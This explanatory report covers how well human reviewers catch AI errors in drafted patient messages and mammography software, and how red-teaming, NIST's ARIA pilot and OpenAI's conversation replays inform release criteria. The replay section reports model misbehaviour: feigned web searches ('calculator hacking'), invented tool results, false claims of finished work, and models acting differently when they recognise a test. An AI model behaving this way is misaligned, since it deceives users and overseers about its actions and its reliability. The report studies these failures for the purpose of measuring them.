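Both experiments took place outside real work, and the one with physicians was small. In the ketoacidosis case, 5 of 20 physicians caught the error, which is consistent with a true detection rate of about 9% to 49%. All the physicians came from one region, and the four planted errors cannot represent everything a model might get wrong. Even a sample this small casts serious doubt on any claim that physicians catch nearly all such errors.

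No real patient depended on the replies in the experiment. In practice, a physician who knows the child may think harder about the symptoms, and one who fears a lawsuit may read more slowly, but interruptions and a full waiting room may make physicians less careful. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

Participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. In the writing experiment, the investigators asked for feedback on every draft and offered a bonus for good feedback. Few products pay users to find mistakes, so these participants had more reason to look for faults than most users do.

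Errors may have been more common in these tests than in practice. Four of the 18 drafts at MedStar (22%) were faulty, and three of the five writing tasks contained an error. People usually become less watchful when errors are rare, so they could catch fewer in real use, and a release check has to correct for this. But frequent errors do not guarantee alertness. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions even though 12 of 40 were wrong. Errors are also common in some products, since 31 of the 44 notes in Biro and Ratwani's second experiment contained at least one.

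Evidence from hospitals suggests that physicians rely on drafts less in real work than they did in the MedStar experiment, where 35% to 45% of them sent each faulty draft unchanged. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, several of them from live use. Clinicians used 12% of about 21,000 drafts in one study and 20% of about 9,600 in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

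A discarded draft cannot mislead the patient, even if the clinician discarded it for its tone and never noticed the error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, clinicians use 20% of drafts, whether or not the drafts are correct, and they miss two-thirds of the errors in the drafts they use. About 7 errors would reach patients, compared with 33 if clinicians used every draft.

This protection will weaken if better writing persuades clinicians to use more drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where the replies came from. Drafts from Epic, which sells medical record software, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Replies from systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected them to need less editing. Cao and colleagues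 note that their study did not establish clinical safety. If clinicians went from using 20% of drafts to 80%, the error rate would have to fall by three-quarters to keep the number of undetected errors the same, assuming that clinicians missed the same share of errors.

Hospital records show that physicians corrected some errors in AI drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. In one, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Such records show only the errors that physicians caught, so they aren't enough to calculate a detection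 rate.

Human review can work well in a related task. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This reduction of almost 90% is far better than what the physicians achieved with the four faulty drafts. Much of the gap may exist because a doctor who checks her own dictation already knows what the note should say, while a physician who checks a drafted reply has to work out the right answer from the patient's message.

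## Mammography software: tests of radiologists using the product

The experiments with drafted messages are recent and small, but software for breast screening has a much longer record. Since 1998, radiologists in the United States have had software to help them read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Researchers have tested such products in laboratories, in hundreds of thousands of routine examinations and in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women.

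The original products, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), mark places on the image that may be abnormal, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software can mark healthy tissue, which the radiologist should ignore, or leave a cancer unmarked, which the radiologist has to find without help.

### Standalone performance and performance with a reader

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers of CAD software to benchmark its standalone performance, meaning how well it marks known abnormalities and avoids marking anything else without a clinician. For mammography products, the federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw also requires tests of whether the software improves the performance of the people who read the images. A developer that cannot show an improvement does not meet the regulation's conditions, so reader performance is a blocking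 criterion set by a regulator.

FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how to run the reader study. The developer collects mammograms from women whose diagnosis is known, for instance from a biopsy or later examinations. In the most efficient design, every radiologist reads every case both with and without the software. With 10 radiologists and 200 cases, the study produces 2,000 readings with the software and 2,000 without.

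The order of the readings should match how the product works. If the software shows its marks only after the radiologist has finished her own reading, she can do both readings in one session. If the marks are available from the start, she reads half of the cases with the software and half without, then swaps the halves at least four weeks later, which gives her time to forget the images.

For each case, the radiologist decides whether she would recall the woman and rates how suspicious the images look. The recall decisions give the sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom she recalls) and the specificity (the share of healthy women whom she does not). The ratings give the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that she rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With R radiologists,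 the main result is the average change:

average change = (1/R) × sum over radiologists of (AUC with software − AUC without software)

The margin of error has to allow for both the choice of radiologists and the choice of cases. If ten radiologists each read the same 200 mammograms, the test produces 2,000 readings but still covers only 200 women. A gain that comes from two unusually responsive radiologists may not recur with a different group of ten.

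FDA recommends that developers set the success criteria and the scoring method before the study begins. The readers should resemble the product's future users, and the clinicians who decide the correct answers should not also serve as readers. A company that wants to reuse its test images should keep them from the staff who develop the software, who could otherwise tune the software to those images.

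### The 1998 approval and the results in routine practice

The FDA approved the first CAD product for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998. Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues published the main evidence for it in *Radiology* in 2000. They collected 427 earlier mammograms of women in whom screening later found cancer. Panels of radiologists reviewed these without knowing the outcome and judged that 115 had warranted a recall. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77%. The investigators also found that 14 radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before getting the software and 7.6% after, so the marks did not seem to cause more false alarms.

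The investigators counted 542 detectable cancers, of which radiologists had originally caught 427, or 79%. If the radiologists had acted on every correct mark from the software, they would have caught 516, or 95%. But the study of missed cancers tested only the software, and the study of recall rates did not test whether radiologists found more cancers. The evidence therefore did not show whether radiologists would believe the correct marks they saw.

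There was reason to doubt that a radiologist would heed a correct mark. Suppose the software places two marks on each examination, and 5 of 1,000 women have cancer. If it marks four of the cancers once each, only 4 of its 2,000 marks are useful. A radiologist who has correctly ignored hundreds of marks in a row may well ignore the next one, even if it marks a cancer.

Two large studies later examined routine practice. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms that 222,135 women had between 1998 and 2002 at 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during that time. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. A total of 271 radiologists read them between 2003 and 2009.

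| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, with CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Fenton's study found a statistically significant drop in specificity and a gain in sensitivity that was not significant. The drop in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by almost 20%. Some of this may reflect inexperience, because the radiologists had only just begun to use the software. Lehman's data come from later years, when radiologists were familiar with CAD, and show no extra false alarms but still no benefit. Radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it had lower sensitivity when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29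 to 0.97).

Neither study assigned the software at random, so facilities with CAD may have differed in other ways from those without it. But such differences seem unlikely to have hidden a rise in sensitivity from 79% to 95%. The early tests used a sensible set of cases, the cancers that radiologists had missed, but they did not test the software as radiologists would use it.

### Twenty-seven radiologists and twelve wrong suggestions

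In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what radiologists do when software is wrong. The 27 participants read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide on the next step. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the investigators. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

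| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating, correct suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had interpreted mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years, according to the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

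Each radiologist saw ten correct suggestions from the supposed AI before the first error could appear, which made the system look credible. This resembles real use more closely than a test that starts with an error, since people normally encounter a product's mistakes after a run of good results. But every participant saw the same opening, so the experiment could not measure how much it affected the results. That would have required a second group who saw errors from the start.

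The 27 radiologists gave correct ratings about 27% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and wrong ratings about 19% of the time when it was correct. Treating these as detection and false alarm rates gives a d′ of roughly 0.2, close to the estimate of 0.3 for the chatbot users in Bean's trial. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because this calculation counts radiologists as missing the error if they rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one.

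The fall from about 80% to 20% also overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the 80% already includes any help from correct ones. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time unaided, for example, wrong suggestions would have lowered its accuracy by 40 points, not 60.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Following such a suggestion may lead to needless tests, while following one that is too low can delay a cancer diagnosis. A release criterion for this kind of product would need separate limits for errors in each direction.

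### How average performance can improve while detection gets worse

Dratsch and colleagues studied incorrect advice, while *Augmentation or erosion* reports an eye-tracking experiment on what happens when software gives no warning about a cancer. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI system missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the investigators deliberately included many AI errors, but the same people read the same cases both ways, so the comparison does not depend on differences between readers.

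A product can make radiologists miss more of the cancers it fails to flag and still pass a reader study. Suppose software flags 85 of 100 cancers. Without it, radiologists find 75% of those 85 and 71% of the other 15, or about 74 in total. With it, they find 90% of the flagged cancers but only 39% of the others, or about 82 in total. Sensitivity rises by 8 points, even though radiologists catch little more than half as many of the cancers the software missed.

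The total number of cancers found matters more when the choice is between releasing this product and having no product. The share of the software's misses that radiologists catch matters when the developer changes the product. If an update made the software flag only 70 of the 100 cancers, the radiologists would find about 75, and nearly all of the benefit would disappear. They would find 84 if they still caught 71% of the unflagged cancers.

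Averages also don't show whether radiologists changed their minds for good or bad reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised a reading after seeing the AI output. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly among noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI system more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI system. Radiologists can catch a wrong suggestion by looking at the image again, as they must to notice an overlooked finding, but not by deferring to the system.

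### A proposal to rely on standalone tests for expert users

In October 2025, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review before sale for manufacturers that already had clearance for a similar device. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* identifies the petitioner as Harrison.ai. The American College of Radiology's response, *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), raises the possibility that if the FDA limited the exempted products to people qualified to interpret images without them, reader studies might become less relevant and the agency could consider accepting standalone performance criteria instead.

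Being qualified did not ensure that the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, or those whose sensitivity did not improve with CAD, would find the software's mistakes or act on its correct marks. The suggestion still has some logic, because a qualified radiologist can in principle recognise an error that a layperson would accept. The association also asked for continuous monitoring in a national registry, which could catch some problems after release.

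The FDA denied the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. It cited variable device performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

The best evidence on modern software comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden's public screening programme. The investigators randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software, Transpara version 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The radiologists saw the software's output as they read.

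The investigators first checked the results for 80,033 women to make sure cancer detection had not fallen. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises that analysis and the later analyses of all 105,934 participants.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
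| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. Interval cancers are those found between one screening and the next. Some are new and fast-growing, and others were already visible on the mammogram but missed by both the software and the radiologists, so the rate partly reflects undetected errors. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard reading but does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

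Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next round (interval cancers). Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found later or perhaps never caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, saw a sign of real benefit in the additional cancers because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48). But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the size of the benefit to patients is uncertain.

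MASAI had much better results than the studies of CAD in routine practice. More accurate software is one likely reason. Another may be that the software's score determined how many radiologists read each examination, which directed their time towards women at higher risk. The trial tested the software, the display and this reading rule together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A clinic that bought the same software but had one radiologist read every examination would be using an untested procedure.

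*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. The software could not influence the initial readings, so radiologists could rely on it too much only in the discussion.

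Software also changes after a trial. In the comparison of versions, the older version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads. That should help, but the examinations read by one radiologist would contain even fewer cancers, and that radiologist might become less careful, an effect that scores on old mammograms cannot measure.

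### Why reader studies can miss what happens in practice

Few products get a trial as large as MASAI. RSNA said in its comments on the petition that prospective trials of AI-based medical devices remain relatively lacking. The FDA accepts reader studies partly because cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so a trial in real conditions has to be very large. Developers keep reader studies small by including a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined how high prevalence and AI support affect radiologists, using equal numbers of women with and without cancer.

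The fewer the cancers in a set of examinations, the less likely an unmarked examination is to contain one. Suppose software leaves 15% of cancers and 50% of healthy examinations unmarked. If half of the women in a reader study have cancer, 23% of the unmarked examinations contain one, and a sensible radiologist will search them all carefully. If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, the figure is 0.2%. A radiologist who reads hundreds of images a week at that rate has much less reason to keep looking, so the study may overstate how often she finds cancers that the software missed.

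The FDA lists several other factors that could distort the results. As with the drafted messages, the decisions in these tests don't affect any patient. When radiologists read each case without the software and then immediately with it, some of the improvement may come from the extra time a second look gives them. They may also put less effort into the unaided reading because they expect help, which makes the software look more useful. To counter this, the agency suggests skipping the aided reading for a random share of cases and telling the radiologist only after she has finished the unaided one.

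The FDA also advises against selecting cases based on how well the software did on them. Following this advice keeps a developer from inflating the average result by filling the study with the software's successes, but it also leaves few errors to study. If the software misses 12 of 100 cancers, ten radiologists produce 120 readings of missed cancers, all from the same 12 women. To estimate reliably how often radiologists catch the software's errors, a developer needs a separate set of cases with many more errors, and should keep the results from that set out of the estimate of average benefit.

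A reader study is also too short to show how people change after months of using a product. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion* describes 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced software that flags growths in the bowel. The share of procedures in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after, and it was not randomised, so other changes may explain the drop. If radiologists' skills declined in the same way, a later reader study could report a larger benefit from the software simply because its users had become worse without it.

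## Red-teaming and replayed conversations before launch

A reader study built from typical cases contains few of the software's mistakes, so a team testing whether users notice them needs another source of wrong outputs. Red-teaming can provide one, because testers try to make the product fail and can save the wrong outputs they get.

Ordinary red-teaming shows that a failure can occur, but not how often it happens in normal use or whether users notice it. NIST's orientation slides for testers describe the aim as finding out whether they can get an application to break its rules. A single failure may be enough to stop a launch if the harm would be unacceptable at any frequency. If testers find no failures, the product may be safe or they may have lacked ideas. A blocking criterion based on red-teaming should therefore state the testers' effort as well as the required result, for example "five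 dietitians each spend two days trying and never get a recipe that contains a declared allergen."

Some failures are much easier to notice than others. Most people with a nut allergy would notice peanut butter in a recipe. Someone cooking for a guest with coeliac disease, who must avoid gluten, could more easily overlook ordinary soy sauce, which contains wheat.

### Finding the errors that users miss

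A team can find errors that users miss by adding a second step to red-teaming. The testers first collect outputs that are wrong but look right, and an expert confirms the errors. People from the intended user group then judge these outputs, mixed with correct ones, without knowing which are which. They should make the decision a user would make, such as whether to cook a recipe and what to change, because asking them to find the mistake would make them search harder than usual.

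In a hypothetical test of a meal planner for people who cook for someone with coeliac disease, testers collect recipes with three kinds of error. Fifty people then each judge 12 recipes, one with each kind of error and nine with none.

| Error in the recipe | People who missed it | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soy sauce | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Ingredients for four people instead of eight | 15 of 50 | 30% |
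| Wheat flour to thicken a sauce | 5 of 50 | 10% |

People missed the soy sauce most often, so the team would start there. It might deal with the flour next, because the flour could make a guest ill. People missed the wrong quantities more often than the flour, but those would only make the dinner too small. If participants also rejected 45 of the 450 correct recipes they saw, the false alarm rate would be 10%.

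The ranking is more useful than the average miss rate of 33%, because the testers looked for convincing errors and people would probably catch more of the product's typical ones. With 50 participants, small gaps in the ranking could easily be chance, but a gap as large as the one between soy sauce and flour is very unlikely to be. Each kind of error should appear in several recipes, because people may miss a single example for reasons unrelated to its type.

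Red-teamers cannot replace the participants, because they know what they were trying to provoke. In its pilot evaluation of chatbots, NIST asked its red-teamers whether it was obvious when a violation occurred and told them to answer "rarely" if they were unsure, but their answers do not show whether ordinary users would have noticed.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

That pilot was part of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme that combines model testing, red-teaming and field testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each application had to perform at least one of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal or planning a trip. NIST used spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. The meal task represented risks of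 personalisation, such as harmful bias, and the trip task represented the risk of confident false statements.

Model testing used a short list of fixed prompts for each task. The eight meal prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a budget of $50. Red-teamers tried to make the application break its rules by giving prohibited information or withholding permitted information. In field testing, people chatted about any topic they liked, then used the application for a purpose of their own, such as planning a meal that fitted their diet. They continued until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. NIST expects field testing to show whether, how often and for whom an application contributes to a good or bad outcome.

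Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations from the three kinds of test. In the first, uncalibrated round, they were asked whether the application had broken a rule, and answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. They could not decide in 15% of their answers, even though judging this was their task. In a smaller set of calibrated labels, 49 out of 267 were violations. Neither set gives a failure rate for ordinary use, because both include red-team conversations.

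NIST printed scores for three of the applications, one for each task, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. The scores for rule violations were:

| Test and source of the score | Trip planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, annotators | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Red-teaming, annotators | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |
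| Field testing, users' own answers | 3.33 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. But for each application, annotators gave red-team conversations a higher risk score than ordinary ones. The fixed prompts led to higher risk scores than field testing for two applications and a lower score for the trip planner. Each task had only three to eight fixed prompts, so a different list might have changed how they compared with field testing.

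The close match between users' and annotators' scores for the trip planner, 3.33 and 3.42, is probably a coincidence. Users were asked whether the application had given them information that was not factual, and chose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If NIST spread these answers evenly over its scale, "disagree" becomes 3.33. The typical user therefore probably reported receiving no false information.

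NIST's way of combining scores creates a further problem for anyone who wants to use them as a release criterion. The overall field-testing score for each application is the average of the annotators' score and the users' score. The trip planner got 3.06 from annotators and 1.67 from users, for an overall score of 2.36. Suppose annotators give two products a 4 each. If users notice the first product's errors and also give it a 4, its overall score is 4. If they notice none of the second product's errors and give it a 0, its overall score is 2, so it looks half as risky because its errors are harder to notice.

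The pilot also collected data that could give an approximate detection rate. After each field test, users said whether the application had violated their requirements and how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip. Investigators could count how many users in the conversations where annotators found a violation reported no violation and planned to go ahead. The published scores don't include this count because they average the annotators' labels and the users' answers separately.

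NIST plans to write the annotators' and users' questions together, which would make such comparisons easier. It also plans to report the uncertainty of its scores. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind. ARIA is not a certification programme (GovCIO Media, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*), so it sets no score that a product must reach before release.

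### Replaying real conversations with a new model

ARIA had to recruit people to produce ordinary conversations. A company with a product already in use has millions of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes how the company uses these to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to an earlier model, along with the conversation before each message.
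2. Remove the earlier model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Use other models to search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds.
4. Treat these counts as a forecast, then repeat the count on real conversations if the new model goes on sale.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for either.

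The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Most of the other nine involved misleading users, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although the model had already been released and they had improved the method since then. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

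The replays correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the percentages but not that they came from only 13 cases. The standard tests covered nine kinds of harmful content, so three changes of model gave 27 comparisons, and the 13 cases were those in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27, the replays were right 20 times and the standard tests 16 times.

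Three of the standard tests' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any in the tests, so the tests could not show which model was worse and predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. The replays made one wrong prediction, which was that sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2. The rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

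Williams and colleagues compared their replay-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The replay-based forecasts were closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a test planned in advance found no overall advantage. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8 of 11 cases. These cases matter most for a release, because a team that always assumes no change will never predict a new problem.

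Replays also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. When the investigators asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. In each of six conventional test sets, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as evaluations.

### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues also asked whether replays could reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Their sample contained one new example, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched the web. They say an automated review of replayed conversations would have found this before release. But they ran that review after release, and it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that replays would reveal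 others.

Users could easily miss a failure like calculator hacking. The number may be correct even though its apparent source is false, and someone who believes a figure comes from a web page has less reason to check it.

The method was much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do this. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for four kinds of misleading behaviour.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
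|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Presenting information as true when the model's reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The replays correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. They also predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, but it tripled, making the actual rate 21 times the forecast. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have met it in the forecast but exceeded it in use.

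OpenAI reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5. A team cannot tell in advance which ones will be far off, so it needs a margin between the forecast and the limit, especially for behaviour that depends on tools.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, which let them separate the two causes. Without the differences between replay and product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main difference was the software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed.

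Tools are harder to reproduce, because websites and files change and an unreleased model could do damage with access to live systems. In a further experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another language model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a GPT-5.4-based detector mistook the resulting sessions for the real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without this help, the figure was 11.6%.

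### What a replay shows about users

A replayed conversation ends with the new model's reply, which no user reads. The user's next message in the original conversation responded to the earlier model, so it cannot show whether the user would have noticed a mistake in the new reply. Replays measure how often the model misbehaves, but a team still has to test with people to measure how often users notice errors.

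The 20 kinds of misbehaviour also do not include ordinary mistakes. A made-up fact counts only if the model's reasoning indicates that the fact is false, so a wrong dose that the model treats as correct does not count. OpenAI says the method could be used for any property of a model's replies. A team could therefore also count wrong doses if it had a reliable way to recognise them.

For the meal planner, replayed conversations would show how often each error occurs, which red-teaming cannot. Suppose they show ordinary soy sauce in 2 of every 1,000 gluten-free recipes and wheat flour in 15. Users miss 60% of the soy sauce errors and 10% of the flour errors, so about 1.2 recipes with soy sauce and 1.5 with flour would go unnoticed per 1,000. Flour would therefore cause more unnoticed errors, even though users are most likely to miss soy sauce.

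Replays could also provide more typical errors for a user study than red-teamers do. The team would need permission to show participants other people's conversations, or would have to rewrite them. It could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from people who agreed to their release. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, and the resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it contains few of the uses that newer tools have made possible.

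Red-teaming remains necessary for rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. A company with an entirely new product has no earlier conversations to replay, and an established company's customers may use a more capable model differently.

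### Anthropic on single-prompt tests

In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that many safety tests are too short and measure the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that a model that responds well to a first message may respond badly by the fifth. A single-prompt test would miss this decline.

Anthropic also criticised tests that only count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, even though a person in crisis needs support and directions to human help. The company recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The same reasoning supports reporting users' detection and false alarm rates together.

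Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes Anthropic's proposed alternative, in which one model plays the user and responds to each answer from the model under test. The conversation fails if any answer is inappropriate. This rule produces higher failure rates than scoring each answer separately. If each answer has a 1% chance of being inappropriate, independently of the others, a conversation with ten answers has a 9.6% chance of failing (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A release criterion therefore has to state whether its limit applies to answers or conversations.

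A simulated user responds to the new answer, which nobody does in OpenAI's replays. But the simulated patients in Bean's trial chose the right action more often than real participants did, so simulated users may also notice errors that people would miss. Anthropic's method can show how a model behaves over several turns, but a team would have to compare its simulated users with real ones before using it to estimate how often users notice errors.

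Both companies use language models to grade the results. Anthropic warns that such graders may give longer answers higher scores, or rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning, and it recommends checking them against human experts. OpenAI uses the same grader to measure misbehaviour before and after release. If the grader misses half of the cases both times, OpenAI's forecast will match the rate measured after release, even though both are half the true rate.

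## Rules that require evidence about users: medical devices, EU high-risk systems and driver assistance

OpenAI and Anthropic design their own tests and largely decide which results would stop a launch. In some fields, regulators require or recommend evidence about the people who will use a product, as in US guidance on medical devices, the European Union's AI Act, and an international regulation for cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. None of these sets a minimum rate at which users must detect errors.

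| | US medical devices | EU high-risk AI systems | Driver assistance under UN Regulation No. 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show about users | They can do the tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly | They can oversee the system effectively | The system keeps drivers engaged and does not mislead them about what it can do |
| Test | Observed use by at least 15 people per user group | The provider chooses | Audit of the safety documents, track tests and road tests |
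| Pass mark | No number, but the company must explain every serious error | Thresholds that the provider sets in advance | Limits on how long the system may tolerate inattention |
| Document | Human factors report | Technical documentation | Application for type approval |
| Who checks it | The FDA, for some devices | Often only the provider before sale | A national approval authority |

### How the FDA wants manufacturers to test users

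FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) covers the screens, controls, alarms, labels and instructions through which people use a device. The manufacturer lists everything users do with the device and identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could seriously harm the patient or the user if done wrongly or not done at all.

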